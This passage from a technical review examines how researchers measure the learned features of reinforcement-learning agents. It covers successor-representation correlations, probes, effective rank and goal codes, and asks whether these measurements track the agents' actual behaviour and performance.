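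*Representational similarity analysis*, a general method from neuroscience, avoids the problem by comparing distances, so no feature needs a label. The researcher measures the distance between the feature vectors of every two states, and between their SR rows, then correlates the two lists of distances. With Spearman's coefficient, this method can't distinguish strong clusters from faint ones if they differ only by a constant added to every squared distance. Adding such a constant also leaves a t-SNE map unchanged.

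*Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics* (2026), a study of memory rather than reinforcement learning, uses this approach with Pearson's coefficient. It compares distances between groups of events in a four-dimensional space with distances between the groups' SR rows. It also repeats the comparison without the identity matrix I, the part of the SR that counts the starting state. That part adds 1 to a different entry in each row, so two states have different rows even if the same states always follow them. A two-dimensional picture of the SR rows kept only 36.1% of their variance, so distances in the picture could differ a lot from distances between the full rows.

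Training a decoder, a small network that predicts the SR from the features, also avoids the pairing problem. Chua and colleagues did this in the Center-Wall maze and measured the average squared error. Their own agent, Simple SF, had low errors whether it saw the whole maze or only part of it. The reconstruction and random-features agents had low errors in the partially observable version but high errors in the fully observable one.

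A decoder tests whether the features contain the necessary information, not whether they are organised like the SR. If every state has its own feature vector, even a random one, a flexible enough decoder can memorise each state's row of the SR. To rule out memorisation, the researcher has to test the decoder on states held out of training.

### Six agents and their scores

The average rank correlations in Center-Wall were as follows.

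| Agent | Partially observable, before training | After | Fully observable, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple SF | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Orthogonality | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| All losses | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Pretrained | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Reconstruction | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Random features | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

In the fully observable maze, the correlation was 0.34 for the orthogonality agent and 0.33 for Simple SF, a difference much smaller than the standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.07. Yet when Chua and colleagues emptied the replay buffer at each change of task, Simple SF learned well and the orthogonality agent struggled. The correlation, like the maps, therefore failed to distinguish the two agents.

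The correlation was higher for Simple SF and the orthogonality agent than for the random-features, reconstruction and pretrained agents, which earned lower returns even when the buffer was not cleared. In the fully observable Inverted-LWalls maze, Simple SF scored 0.33 and the orthogonality agent 0.32, while the other three scored 0.20 or less.

The all-losses agent had no clear clusters on its map of the fully observable Center-Wall maze, but the rank correlation between its features and the SR rose from 0.10 to 0.26. The map didn't show this increase in similarity.

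In the partially observable maze, the Simple SF network scored 0.24 before training and 0.32 after. The untrained score was probably this high because neighbouring positions look alike to the agent. Without that baseline, a reader might have attributed the whole 0.32 to training.

In the partially observable maze, the all-losses agent finished with a correlation of 0.34, higher than Simple SF's, and also improved more. This contradicts the caption to these results, which says Simple SF had the highest correlation and improved the most. The all-losses agent's learning was unstable in the experiments with an emptied buffer.

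Returns in this version of the maze don't follow the correlations closely either. When the buffer kept its contents, Simple SF performed about as well as the agents it was compared with, although its correlation was 0.32 and the pretrained agent's was 0.17. Correlation and performance agree better in the partially observable Inverted-LWalls maze, where Simple SF had the highest correlation (0.34, against 0.30 or less for the others) and also relearned tasks faster.

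The averages hide large differences between positions. Chua and colleagues drew heatmaps of the correlation at each position. Unlike a single score, these show where the features are wrong. For the random-features agent in the partially observable Inverted-LWalls maze, the average was about 0.25 both before and after training, but the correlations at individual positions included values near zero and as high as 0.46.

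Simple SF's average gain in correlation in the partially observable Center-Wall maze was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard deviation appears to describe the spread across positions. If it does, and the spread is roughly bell-shaped, the correlation fell at about a quarter of the positions.

Chua and colleagues also weighted their results so that positions, headings and actions the policy rarely produces count for less. This stops rare states from distorting the average, but if an agent always turns back at a doorway, the room beyond it will hardly affect the score.

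### Why the scores are low

A coefficient of 0.34 is not high. In normally distributed data, it means two randomly chosen entries are in the right order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The features may be inaccurate, but the method can also lower the score.

One cause is the number of states the agent never visits. Suppose an agent in a maze of 100 states walks straight to its goal through 20 of them. The other 80 entries in its SR row are exactly 0, so they all share one rank. A network's outputs are almost never exactly equal, so the network will put those 80 states in an arbitrary order. Even if it ranks everything else correctly, its correlation can't exceed 0.70.

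A wandering agent eventually visits every state, so its row has no zeros and its rank correlation can reach 1. The better policy may therefore have the lower maximum score, so ranking agents by this score is risky. Random exploration turns any zeros into very small numbers, but the ranks then depend on differences too small to matter for behaviour.

The score can also fall because Chua and colleagues define SFs as a total that starts from the next step, while their SR starts from the present one. Counted from the next step, the always-left agent's row for cell 3 is (9, 1, 0) instead of (8.1, 0.9, 1.0), and network Y would score 1 instead of 0.5. The effect shrinks as the maze grows, because only the starting state changes rank. With 100 states, it can lower a perfect score by at most 0.06.

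### A bad policy can score 1

The target is computed from the agent's own policy, so the correlation measures how well the agent's features describe where it will go, not whether the policy is good. If the always-left agent has learned its SR perfectly, it scores 1 in every cell, even though it never reaches a goal in cell 3 from the other two cells.

The same calculation also tests the policy directly with almost no extra computation, because multiplying the SR by the rewards gives the policy's exact values. With a reward of 1 for being in cell 3, the two corridor agents compare as follows.

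| Start | Value of always left | Value of always right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 10 |

A researcher who has already inverted I − γT can therefore report exact returns next to the correlation.

Using the best policy's SR as the target would also expose the always-left agent's poor policy. Its features score −1 in cell 2 and 0 in the end cells when compared with the always-right agent's rows. But many mazes have several equally good routes, each with its own SR. An agent that takes a different shortest path from the one in the target would score lower even though its policy is just as good.

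Either way, the target has one row per state, so it doesn't show how the SFs for different actions in that state should differ.

### Correct ranks, wrong action

Rank correlation also ignores the sizes of the values. Suppose an agent can choose between actions a and b, and each of the two features counts discounted visits to a different place. With w = (1, 1.5), the action values are as follows.

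| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a, true | 9 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Action b, true | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Action a, learned | 9 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Action b, learned | 6 | 2 | 9 |

The learned features are in the correct order within each row, within each column and among all four numbers, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 however the researcher calculates it. The agent will choose a even though b is better.

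If these are the only two places and γ = 0.9, each row should add up to 10. The learned row for b adds up to 8, so checking the totals would reveal the mistake. Features that a network learns without a predefined meaning have no fixed total to check.

Measuring squared error instead of ranks would also show that there is an error, but not whether it changes which action the agent chooses. If the agent had learned (6, 6) for action b, the squared error would be the same as for (6, 2), but the agent would still correctly choose b. A researcher can tell the two errors apart only by comparing the action values.

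### Is the correlation more than chance?

A significance test can greatly exaggerate the evidence when the correlation compares distances between states. A maze with 100 states has 4,950 pairs, but each state belongs to 99 of them, so the distances are not independent. Under a standard formula that assumes independence, a correlation of 0.03 would be significant. With 100 independent observations, the threshold would be about 0.20.

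A permutation test deals with this by shuffling whole states:

1. Compute the correlation between the two tables of distances.
2. Shuffle the states in one table, moving each state's row and column together, and compute the correlation again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real arrangement is the p-value.

Shuffling breaks up every smooth pattern in the maze, so features that vary smoothly with position for any reason, including those of an untrained network, will probably have a higher correlation with the target than their shuffled versions. A more informative test is whether the correlation rises during training in several independent runs. If training made no difference, the correlation would rise in five out of five runs about one time in 32.

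Comparing agents requires a separate test of the difference between their correlations. *Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics* cautions that two correlations need not differ from each other just because one is significant and the other is not. One might fall just above the significance threshold and the other just below it.

### Exact targets closer to behaviour

If an environment is small enough that we can compute its SR, we can also compute its optimal action values and optimal policy. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) used both as targets in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, which studies forward-backward (FB) representation learning, a method that tries to prepare an agent for any reward before it has seen one.

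FB learns two kinds of vector. F describes a state and action under a policy suited to some task, and B describes a state and action that the agent might reach later. Their dot product should measure how often the agent will reach the later state and action from the current ones, relative to how common the later ones are in the training data. Given a reward, the agent computes a task code z from it and chooses the action with the highest F·z.

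The test environment had three states. From the starting state, the agent could stay or move to either of the other two, and once it had moved it could never leave. After 100,000 training steps, Zheng and colleagues measured four things:

- **Error in the predicted futures.** This compares F·B with the exact answer, much as the SR comparison does. It levelled off at about 0.04.
- **Error in the optimal action values.** This tests the numbers from which the agent chooses its actions.
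- **Divergence from the optimal policy.** Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from the best ones. It was about 0.01.
- **Consistency when the reward changes scale.** Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which actions are best, so F should stay the same. The error in the resulting value predictions was about 0.0001, when it should have been zero.

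The researchers conclude that FB fails to converge to the correct answer. The policy measure suggests that this failure would hardly affect behaviour in this environment. If there is one best action and the divergence is minus the logarithm of its probability, a divergence of 0.01 means that the agent chooses that action 99% of the time. Errors in the features and errors in behaviour can therefore look very different in size, so both are worth reporting.

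Zheng and colleagues then tested their own version, one-step FB, which learns F and B for the fixed policy that produced the training data, then improves on that policy once. All its errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps, but they were now measured against the exact values of the fixed policy instead of the optimal ones. These small errors show that one-step FB learned what it was meant to learn, but they don't show that one improvement is enough to act optimally. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks may need more.

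One-step FB had a higher average score than FB in eight of ten larger domains, though several of the differences were small. The biggest difference was for a simulated four-legged robot, where one-step FB scored 645 and FB scored 246. But passing an exact test in a tiny environment did not guarantee good performance in a harder one. In a task with one cube, one-step FB scored 3 and FB scored 2, while HILP, a method that learns distances to goals, scored 30.

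### When no exact target exists

In most environments, researchers can't list all the states, let alone invert a matrix with a row for each. They can still compare an agent's predictions with what happens when it acts.

In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn simulated physics tasks. Besides the network that chooses actions, these agents have a *critic*, which estimates the value of each state. The researchers used Spearman's coefficient to compare the critic's ranking of states with the returns that followed.

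The correlation fell most in the most complex tasks, where the agents also performed worst. But agents trained by replaying selected levels earned higher returns and showed a weaker correlation than agents trained on randomly picked levels. A higher rank correlation was therefore not a reliable sign of a better agent.

Differences in the spread of returns could explain some of this. An agent that succeeds almost everywhere gets similar returns, which are harder to rank than a mixture of easy successes and hopeless failures. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also found that limiting the size of the critic's weights and changing how it learns values improved both the correlation and the returns. These changes affected much else in the network, so showing that better ranking caused the higher returns would take an experiment that changes the ranking and little else.

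If the returns in the comparison are training targets, they partly consist of the critic's own later estimates, so some agreement is built in. Using only the rewards the agent collects avoids this. A critic can also rank states perfectly by their value under a bad policy, just as the always-left agent can have a perfect SR.

SFs allow a similar test. A researcher can start the agent from a chosen state and action, let it follow its policy, record φ at each step and sum the discounted values. The average over many runs is a target for ψ with the same 256 entries, so there is no pairing problem. With γ = 0.99, about 460 steps cover 99% of the total weight. But the test uses the network's learned φ, so if φ has collapsed to the same vector everywhere, ψ can match its target exactly and still be useless.

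The scaling check from Zheng and colleagues needs no exact target either, since it only tests whether the agent's features stay the same when the reward changes in a harmless way. Passing it is necessary but not sufficient, because features that ignore the reward entirely would also pass. Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if runs never end. In a maze where reaching the goal ends the run, a bonus for every step would reward the agent for wandering.

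The test closest to behaviour compares actions in the same state. With a simulator that can return to a saved state, a researcher can force each action in turn, follow the agent's policy from there, and see which action leads to the highest average return. If the agent's own choice is often worse than another action, its policy can be improved.

Measuring the difference in return between two actions can take many runs. Suppose walking the wrong way in a maze lowers the return by 0.012, as it does 50 steps from the goal with γ = 0.99, and returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference then reaches twice its standard error only after about 5,000 runs of each action. It makes sense to start with states where a wrong choice lowers the return much more, such as a doorway the agent must pass through to reach the goal.

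## Studies that compare feature measurements with performance across many agents

Chua and colleagues compared six kinds of agent, too few to show whether agents with better-organised features usually perform better. Other researchers have measured the features of many more agents and checked whether the measurements correlate with performance. They used the full feature vectors, so distortion by t-SNE or UMAP can't explain their results.

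### Six properties and 173 goals

Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a maze on a 15 × 15 grid. They used 30 designs, which differed in the type of unit in the feature layer and in the extra task, if any, that the agent learned alongside the main one, such as rebuilding the image or predicting successor features. Five runs of each design gave 150 encoders. The researchers tested each encoder as follows:

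1. They saved and froze the encoder as soon as the agent had finished 100 runs in a row within 100 steps each.
2. They moved the goal and attached a new, untrained readout.
3. They trained only the readout for 100,000 steps and added up the returns along the way.
4. They compared the total with that of an agent that learned the new task from scratch.

Repeating this for all 173 possible goal positions gave 25,950 combinations of encoder and task.

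The test measures how much the features help an agent learn something new, not how good its present policy is. Every agent could already reach the original goal when the researchers saved its encoder, so the results can't show whether features separate good policies from bad ones. Wang and colleagues analysed poorly trained agents in early experiments, but the results were too inconsistent to support clear conclusions.

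They measured six properties of the features, using 1,000 steps taken by a random policy:

- *Complexity reduction* is high if states with very different values also have very different features, which leaves less work for the readout. Let L be the average of |Vᵢ − Vⱼ| / ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖ over all pairs of states, where V is the agent's value estimate. The score is 1 − L/L_max, where L_max is the largest L of any encoder at any point in training.
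- *Dynamics awareness* is high if consecutive states have similar features. It is (D_random − D_next) / D_random, where D_next is the average distance from a state's features to those of the next state, and D_random is the average distance to those of a randomly chosen state.
- *Orthogonality* is 1 minus the average of |φᵢ·φⱼ| / (‖φᵢ‖ ‖φⱼ‖) over all pairs of states. It is 1 if every two states have feature vectors at right angles.
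- *Sparsity* is the share of features that are zero in an average state.
- *Diversity* is high if the features distinguish states even when their values are similar.
- *Non-interference* is high if learning from some states does little damage to the value estimates for others.

Of these measures, dynamics awareness is closest to what position colouring shows, because consecutive states are neighbours in the maze. Suppose a corridor has 100 cells and the only feature is the cell's number. Neighbouring cells differ by 1 and random pairs by about 33 on average, so dynamics awareness is 0.97, but orthogonality is 0. If each cell instead has a feature of its own, orthogonality is 1 and dynamics awareness is 0, because all the cells are equally far apart in feature space. A suitable readout could choose the right action in every cell from either set of features.

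A weakness of complexity reduction is that it depends on the scale of the features. Doubling all of a network's features and halving the readout weights on them leaves the action values and the policy unchanged but halves L.

### The best features were not at the extremes

Wang and colleagues found that the encoders with the best transfer had high complexity reduction, medium to high dynamics awareness, and medium orthogonality and sparsity, compared with others that used the same type of unit. These encoders were not at the extreme of any property.

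The results depended heavily on the type of unit in the encoder. Some encoders used the standard ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Others used FTA, which turns each number into 20 numbers that are mostly zero. Almost all the FTA encoders helped agents learn faster than agents starting from scratch, even when the new goal was far from the old one. Many ReLU encoders worked very well for goals near the original, but for distant goals, agents using them did worse than agents starting from scratch.

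The link between the properties and transfer also differed between ReLU and FTA encoders. Among ReLU encoders, transfer was clearly worse when complexity reduction or diversity was low. Every FTA encoder scored higher on both than any ReLU encoder, but the FTA encoders that transferred best scored near the bottom of the FTA range. Some ReLU encoders with nearly the same scores transferred very differently. Transfer also depended on the readout. With a linear readout, no pretrained encoder beat learning from scratch.

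To check their results in a harder setting, the researchers trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on three Atari games and tested its frozen encoder on other modes of the same games. The features generally helped agents learn the new modes. In all three games, training reduced L from 4–7 to below 0.25, so complexity reduction increased greatly.

Dynamics awareness rose in Freeway but fell sharply in Space Invaders and Breakout, where even the untrained network gave consecutive frames fairly similar features. In those two games, judging features by how close together they placed consecutive states would have favoured the untrained network over the trained one.

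### Probes that predict performance

The strongest favourable evidence comes from probes, which are simple predictors trained on frozen features. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained encoders on recordings of nine Atari games without using the games' rewards. They then trained two linear probes on each encoder's features, one to predict whether a reward occurred in a given state and the other to predict which action a fully trained agent took there.

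The researchers also trained new agents on top of the frozen encoders, with ten runs per game. In their published figures for nine encoders, the reward probe's accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the agents' average scores. A probing run took 10 minutes, while training one agent took 8 to 12 hours, so probes could save a lot of work.

The action probe's correlation with the same scores was only 0.39. With nine encoders, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be chance. The survey by Echchahed and Castro describes both probes as strongly correlated with performance, but that is true only of the reward probe. The action probe's weak correlation is surprising, because predicting a good player's actions seems closer to having a good policy than predicting rewards. It may be because the action probe's accuracy ranged only from 22.7 to 27.7 out of 100, while the reward probe's ranged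 from 52.7 to 70.3.

Nine encoders is also a small sample, especially since they share most of their design. Near the top of the ranking, where the choice matters most, the reward probe placed an encoder whose agents scored 0.58 above one whose agents scored 0.83 (human performance is 1). The researchers caution that the probe can't rank encoders if rewards are so easy to predict that every encoder does well. As in the maze study, the correlation concerns how well new agents learn from the features, not how well an existing agent acts.

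### Is the probe doing the work?

A probe can score well because it has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To separate the two, they train the same probe on a *control task* with random labels. In their work on language, this could mean giving each word a random part of speech and keeping it the same wherever the word appears. They define

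selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A similar control for a probe that predicts the best action in a maze could assign each cell a random "best" action. If the probe is right 95% of the time on the real actions and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and most of its success could come from memorising cells.

Features can be useful even when selectivity is low. For example, random vectors that represent the cells of a maze can support a perfect policy, but a linear probe can fit random labels to them as well as real ones, so the probe's selectivity is 0.

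*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on random labels must come from the probe alone. One probe reached 74% accuracy on a control task with random parts of speech, only 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the real task, even though other tests had suggested it was the most selective. Features that identify each word already contain the information needed for the control task.

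Researchers can also design a control to rule out one explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a language model's internal states will work when patched into another run. States from early in a chain of reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting how early a state is. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position in the chain, and the real probes still did better than those with shuffled labels. A maze study could similarly shuffle labels within each room to test whether a probe for actions does more than identify the room.

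### The rise and fall of feature rank

Feature rank measures how many independent directions the features use. Put the feature vectors of many states in a table, one row per state, and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the features use each direction. The *effective rank* is the smallest k for which

(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

where d is the number of features. If the singular values are 90, 9.5 and 0.5, the first two make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 2. When features collapse to the same vector everywhere, it is 1.

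In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found that rank and performance often fell together. In Atari agents trained on fixed recordings, the effective rank of the 512 features often ended between 20 and 100, and returns generally fell as it dropped. In a gridworld small enough to compute the optimal action values, a linear readout fit these values less well as the rank fell, which is a plausible reason why a low rank could harm an agent.

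Two years later, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the link between feature rank and performance on a much wider range of agents that learn from recorded data, in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*. With one algorithm, one batch size and a few learning rates, agents with a higher rank performed better. When the researchers added other models and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. The results included low-rank agents with high returns and high-rank agents that performed poorly.

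This is partly because many settings change the rank without changing performance in the same way. Replacing ReLU with tanh, another activation function, raised the effective rank by about 67, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered it by about 54. Across 256 configurations in two games, rank and returns were strongly correlated in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks. ReLU units can "die", meaning they output zero for every input. Each dead unit lowers the highest rank the features can have, and a network with many dead units may lose the ability to learn. A low rank can therefore be a sign of dead units, which tanh networks rarely have.

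Rank also depends on how long an agent has trained. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases:

| Phase | Effective rank | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Drops abruptly, then starts to rise | Low |
| Middle | Rises, then levels off | High |
| Late, in some agents | Collapses, often to 1 | Often collapses |

A low rank can mean that an agent has barely started to learn or that it has trained for too long. After a fixed number of steps, agents with very low learning rates were still in the early phase and those with very high rates had reached the late phase, so both groups had a low rank.

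The researchers also tried using rank to choose the best learning rate without running the agents in the game, and measured how far their choices fell short of the best one. After 2 million training steps, the average shortfall was 0.24 when they chose the agent with the highest rank and 0.45 when they chose the one with the fewest dead units. After 20 million steps, choosing by dead units gave the smaller shortfall, 0.25 compared with 0.40 for rank. The standard errors are around 0.1, so these differences are uncertain, but the results give little reason to trust either measure without knowing how long the agents have trained.

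Newer work still finds that effective rank and returns rise together in some settings. In *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025) added a layer that divides the features into groups and makes the numbers in each group positive and sum to 1. On two simulated humanoid tasks, agents with this layer had a higher effective rank and reached high returns sooner. But the layer also kept the features from growing large, and the agents' value estimates had smaller errors, so the higher rank may not explain the better returns.

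### Two good policies with different features

Agents that perform equally well can organise their features differently depending on how they learned. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained DQN and PPO agents to solve the same labyrinth, using networks that were identical up to the readout. DQN learns action values, while PPO mainly adjusts the policy directly.

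The researchers compared the features of every pair of states. The DQN agent had similar features for states that are equivalent by symmetry, such as matching positions in symmetrical branches of the labyrinth. The PPO agent had similar features for states with the same best action. Only 5% of pairs with the same best action are also equivalent by symmetry.

DQN and PPO also collect their training data differently, which could have explained the result. To separate the two explanations, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent on a smaller labyrinth with the SARSA algorithm. SARSA learns values, as DQN does, but learns from its current policy's experience, as PPO does. The SARSA agent's features resembled the DQN agent's, which suggests that the learning objective matters more than the data.

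A map coloured by best action would therefore probably look tidier for the PPO agent than for the DQN agent, although both solve the labyrinth. In a larger collection of agents trained with one or the other algorithm, tidiness could correlate with returns simply because one algorithm suits the task better.

The features may still matter for later learning. When the researchers moved agents from one Atari game to another, DQN usually benefited from its earlier training, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation, and it comes from three games with three runs each.

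### Predicting the final reward from early features

A measurement would be more useful if it predicted an agent's eventual performance. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) tested a measure called *causal emergence*. It estimates how much all the features together help predict their own future, beyond what any part can predict alone. To make the calculation manageable, they split 64 features into two groups, averaged each group and compared how well the parts and the whole predicted what came next.

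One study trained agents in six environments, using two algorithms and two types of network per environment, with ten runs of each combination. A separate model then predicted each agent's final reward from measurements taken during the first 20% of training. In all six environments, causal emergence predicted final reward better than any single standard measure, including entropy and the effective number of dimensions.

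When the model could use all the standard measures together, causal emergence alone gave worse predictions than they did in four environments, equally good ones in one and better ones in one. Adding it to the standard measures improved the predictions in three environments, so it seems to contain some extra information.

The comparison left out an obvious alternative predictor, the reward that the agent had already earned during that first 20%. An agent that is ahead early will often finish ahead, so a feature measurement is of little practical use unless it predicts the final reward better than early reward does. The results also appear to combine both algorithms and both types of network in each environment. If agents trained with one algorithm usually earn more, a measurement can predict the final reward simply because it differs between the algorithms.

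The direction of the link also varied. In five environments, causal emergence changed over training in the direction associated with higher reward, but in Crafter, a survival game, it changed in the opposite direction. Pigozzi and Levin acknowledge that their results don't show whether causal emergence helps agents learn.

### How a correlation across agents can mislead

Training time alone can produce a correlation between feature measurements and returns. Features and returns both change as an agent learns, so snapshots from different times may show a link between returns and almost any measurement that rises steadily. Pigozzi and Levin removed the time trend from both quantities before measuring how they moved together. Comparing agents after the same number of steps also helps, but Gulcehre and colleagues found that agents with different learning rates may still be at different stages.

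The choice of agents can have just as large an effect. Suppose half the agents in a study have collapsed features and fail, while the other half succeed. Suppose also that every successful agent scores higher on some feature measurement than every failed one, but the measurement is unrelated to returns within each half. The rank correlation across all the agents will be about 0.75, even though the measurement can only detect collapse and doesn't help to choose between agents that work. Wang and colleagues had the opposite problem. They studied only agents that had learned the original task, so their results can't show how the features of failed agents differ.

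Trying many measurements makes a chance finding more likely. If six independent measurements have no real link with performance, there is a 26% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level. Testing them separately on two types of network raises this to 46%. Researchers can also adjust a measurement until it correlates with performance. Wang and colleagues defined L as an average over pairs of states rather than the maximum, partly because the average correlated better with transfer. Applying the finished definition to new agents would give a fairer estimate of the correlation.

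The number of results can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 25,950 encoder-goal pairs in the maze study came from 150 encoders with only 30 designs. Testing one encoder on 173 goals measures precisely how well that encoder transfers, but it adds only one example of how features relate to transfer.

Correlational studies are better at ruling out simple rules than at establishing causes. A single agent with low-rank features and high returns is enough to show that a good policy doesn't require high-rank features. But even a strong correlation across thousands of agents wouldn't show that raising the rank of an agent's features would improve its policy.

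## Experiments that change the features and measure the behaviour

To find out whether organised features cause good behaviour, researchers have to change the organisation, keep everything else the same and see how the agent performs. The few experiments of this kind seem to contradict one another. Replacing accurate distances with random numbers did not affect a maze-running agent's performance. Imposing clusters greatly improved one robot's performance, but a similar change had no effect on another's.

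### Exact directions to a goal

In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) asked how much better an agent would act if it had a perfect description of its goal. Their agents controlled a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. They learned from fixed recordings of movement through simulated mazes, then had to reach new goals. The researchers used two algorithms. GCIVL learns how valuable each state is for reaching a goal and imitates the recorded actions that led to better states. CRL learns to recognise which goals came later in the same recording.

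An existing method describes a goal by its temporal distance (the smallest number of steps) from each of a set of landmarks. Normally a network estimates these distances from the recordings. Sakib and colleagues replaced the estimates with exact distances, which they found by searching outwards from each landmark one cell at a time, and changed nothing else about the agent.

To measure the quality of a code φ(g) for a goal g, they used it to work out how far the goal is from any state s:

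d̂(s,g) = minᵢ [d(aᵢ,s) + φᵢ(g)]

Each sum is the length of a route from s to the goal through landmark aᵢ, and the estimate is the length of the shortest route. In the horseshoe maze, with landmarks at A and C, the exact code for a goal at D is (3, 1). From B, the route through A has length 1 + 3 = 4 and the route through C has length 1 + 1 = 2, which is the correct distance. The quality of a code is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true distances.

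These experiments did not use probes, because a probe can learn the distances from any code that identifies the goal. One probe scored at least 0.997 whether it received learned codes, a random projection or just the goal's coordinates.

On antmaze-large, a big maze for the ant, GCIVL agents had the following success rates.

| Description of the goal | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Learned distances | 32.2 |
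| Exact distances | 30.0 |
| Random numbers, fixed for each cell | 31.9 |
| The goal's raw observation | 15.7 |

The random codes worked as well as the exact ones, even though their rank correlation with the true distances was only 0.004. The agent did better with any of the three codes than with the raw observation, so it used them, but apparently for little more than telling one goal from another.

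Sakib and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to the exact distances. One type of noise affected only the most distant quarter. At its strongest, this noise left the order of nearby goals almost perfect, but distant goals had a correlation of −0.41, so the code tended to rank them backwards. Success fell by only 6.4 percentage points for GCIVL and 5.1 for CRL. Across the types of noise, the correlation between a code's quality and success was between 0.21 and 0.27, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

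These results don't rule out a small benefit. The comparison of exact with learned distances used eight training runs of each and gave a 95% interval from 11.3 points worse to 6.9 points better.

Six of nine combinations of maze and algorithm showed no clear difference between exact and learned distances. In the other three, exact distances raised success by 6.4 points for the humanoid with GCIVL and by 19.5 points in pointmaze-medium with CRL, but lowered it by 8.2 points in pointmaze-medium with GCIVL. In pointmaze-large, CRL agents succeeded 43% of the time with exact distances and between 15% and 32% with noisy ones. The researchers draw no conclusion from that comparison, because each noisy setting had only two runs and the runs with exact distances varied widely. Still, the two largest apparent benefits of accurate distances both came from CRL agents controlling the point, which suggests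 that the main result may not hold for every learner.

### Codes for the agent's own position

The same kinds of code made a large difference when Sakib and colleagues used them to add the agent's current cell to its observation, again on antmaze-large with GCIVL.

| Code for the agent's position | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0 |
| Exact distances | 64.7 |
| Random numbers | 71.5 |
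| Distances with strong noise in the farthest quarter | 77.6 |
| Distances with strong noise throughout | 84.5 |

Every code more than doubled success, and exact distances helped least. The gap between exact distances and random numbers could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −4.8 to 18.3 points, but there is no sign that the more accurate geometry was better.

A map coloured by position would probably look tidy for the exact codes and shapeless for the random ones, so a researcher judging by the maps would expect the exact codes to work better.

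Sakib and colleagues suggest that the network mainly needs to tell positions apart, which is hard when neighbouring cells have almost the same code. But similarity between neighbours may also help. In another experiment, they replaced the codes with sine and cosine waves computed from the agent's coordinates, which requires no knowledge of the maze. With learned goal codes, success rose from 32.2% to 83.9%. Waves about eight cells long worked best. They give neighbouring cells related values but separate distant ones, whereas very short waves are more like random codes. The noisy distances may have worked well for a similar reason, since they combine each cell's rough position with a distinct label.

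Experiments did not support simpler explanations. Doubling the width of the network that chooses actions had no effect, and rescaling the coordinates to match the other inputs cut the success rate to 7.1%. The researchers still don't know exactly why distinct positions help so much.

The benefits appeared only in complex navigation, not in tasks where a robot handles objects or in the point mazes, where the agent's coordinates already make up most of its observation. The codes are also inputs that the researchers supplied rather than hidden features that the network learned, so an agent given random codes might still develop hidden features that vary smoothly with position.

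### A network that can use the distances

The agents in these experiments received the goal code and the observation joined into one list. Sakib and colleagues also tried *cross-attention*, in which the network uses the agent's state to set the weight of each landmark. When the value and action networks both used cross-attention, success on antmaze-large was as follows.

| Goal code | Joined list | Cross-attention |
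|---|---|---|
| Learned distances | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| Exact distances | 30.0 | 63.2 |

When the network used cross-attention, performance was 27 points higher with the exact distances than with the learned ones. The lack of benefit in the main experiment was therefore partly due to how the network combined its inputs.

It is less clear what the network did with the exact distances. Its attention went mostly to landmarks near the goal, wherever the agent was, so it didn't seem to be finding the shortest route through a landmark. Some of the improvement may also have come from using the agent's state to set the weights, which gives the network another way to represent position. When the agent already had a position code, cross-attention added only 8.9 points, which could be chance. Testing random goal codes with cross-attention would show whether the distances themselves mattered.

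### Clusters in robots that imitate

Some researchers have changed the learned features, mostly in robots that learn by imitating an expert. Their work builds on *neural collapse*, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in image classifiers in 2020. Late in training, the features of all images in a class gather around one centre, and the centres of the different classes become evenly spaced. With three classes, the centres form an equilateral triangle.

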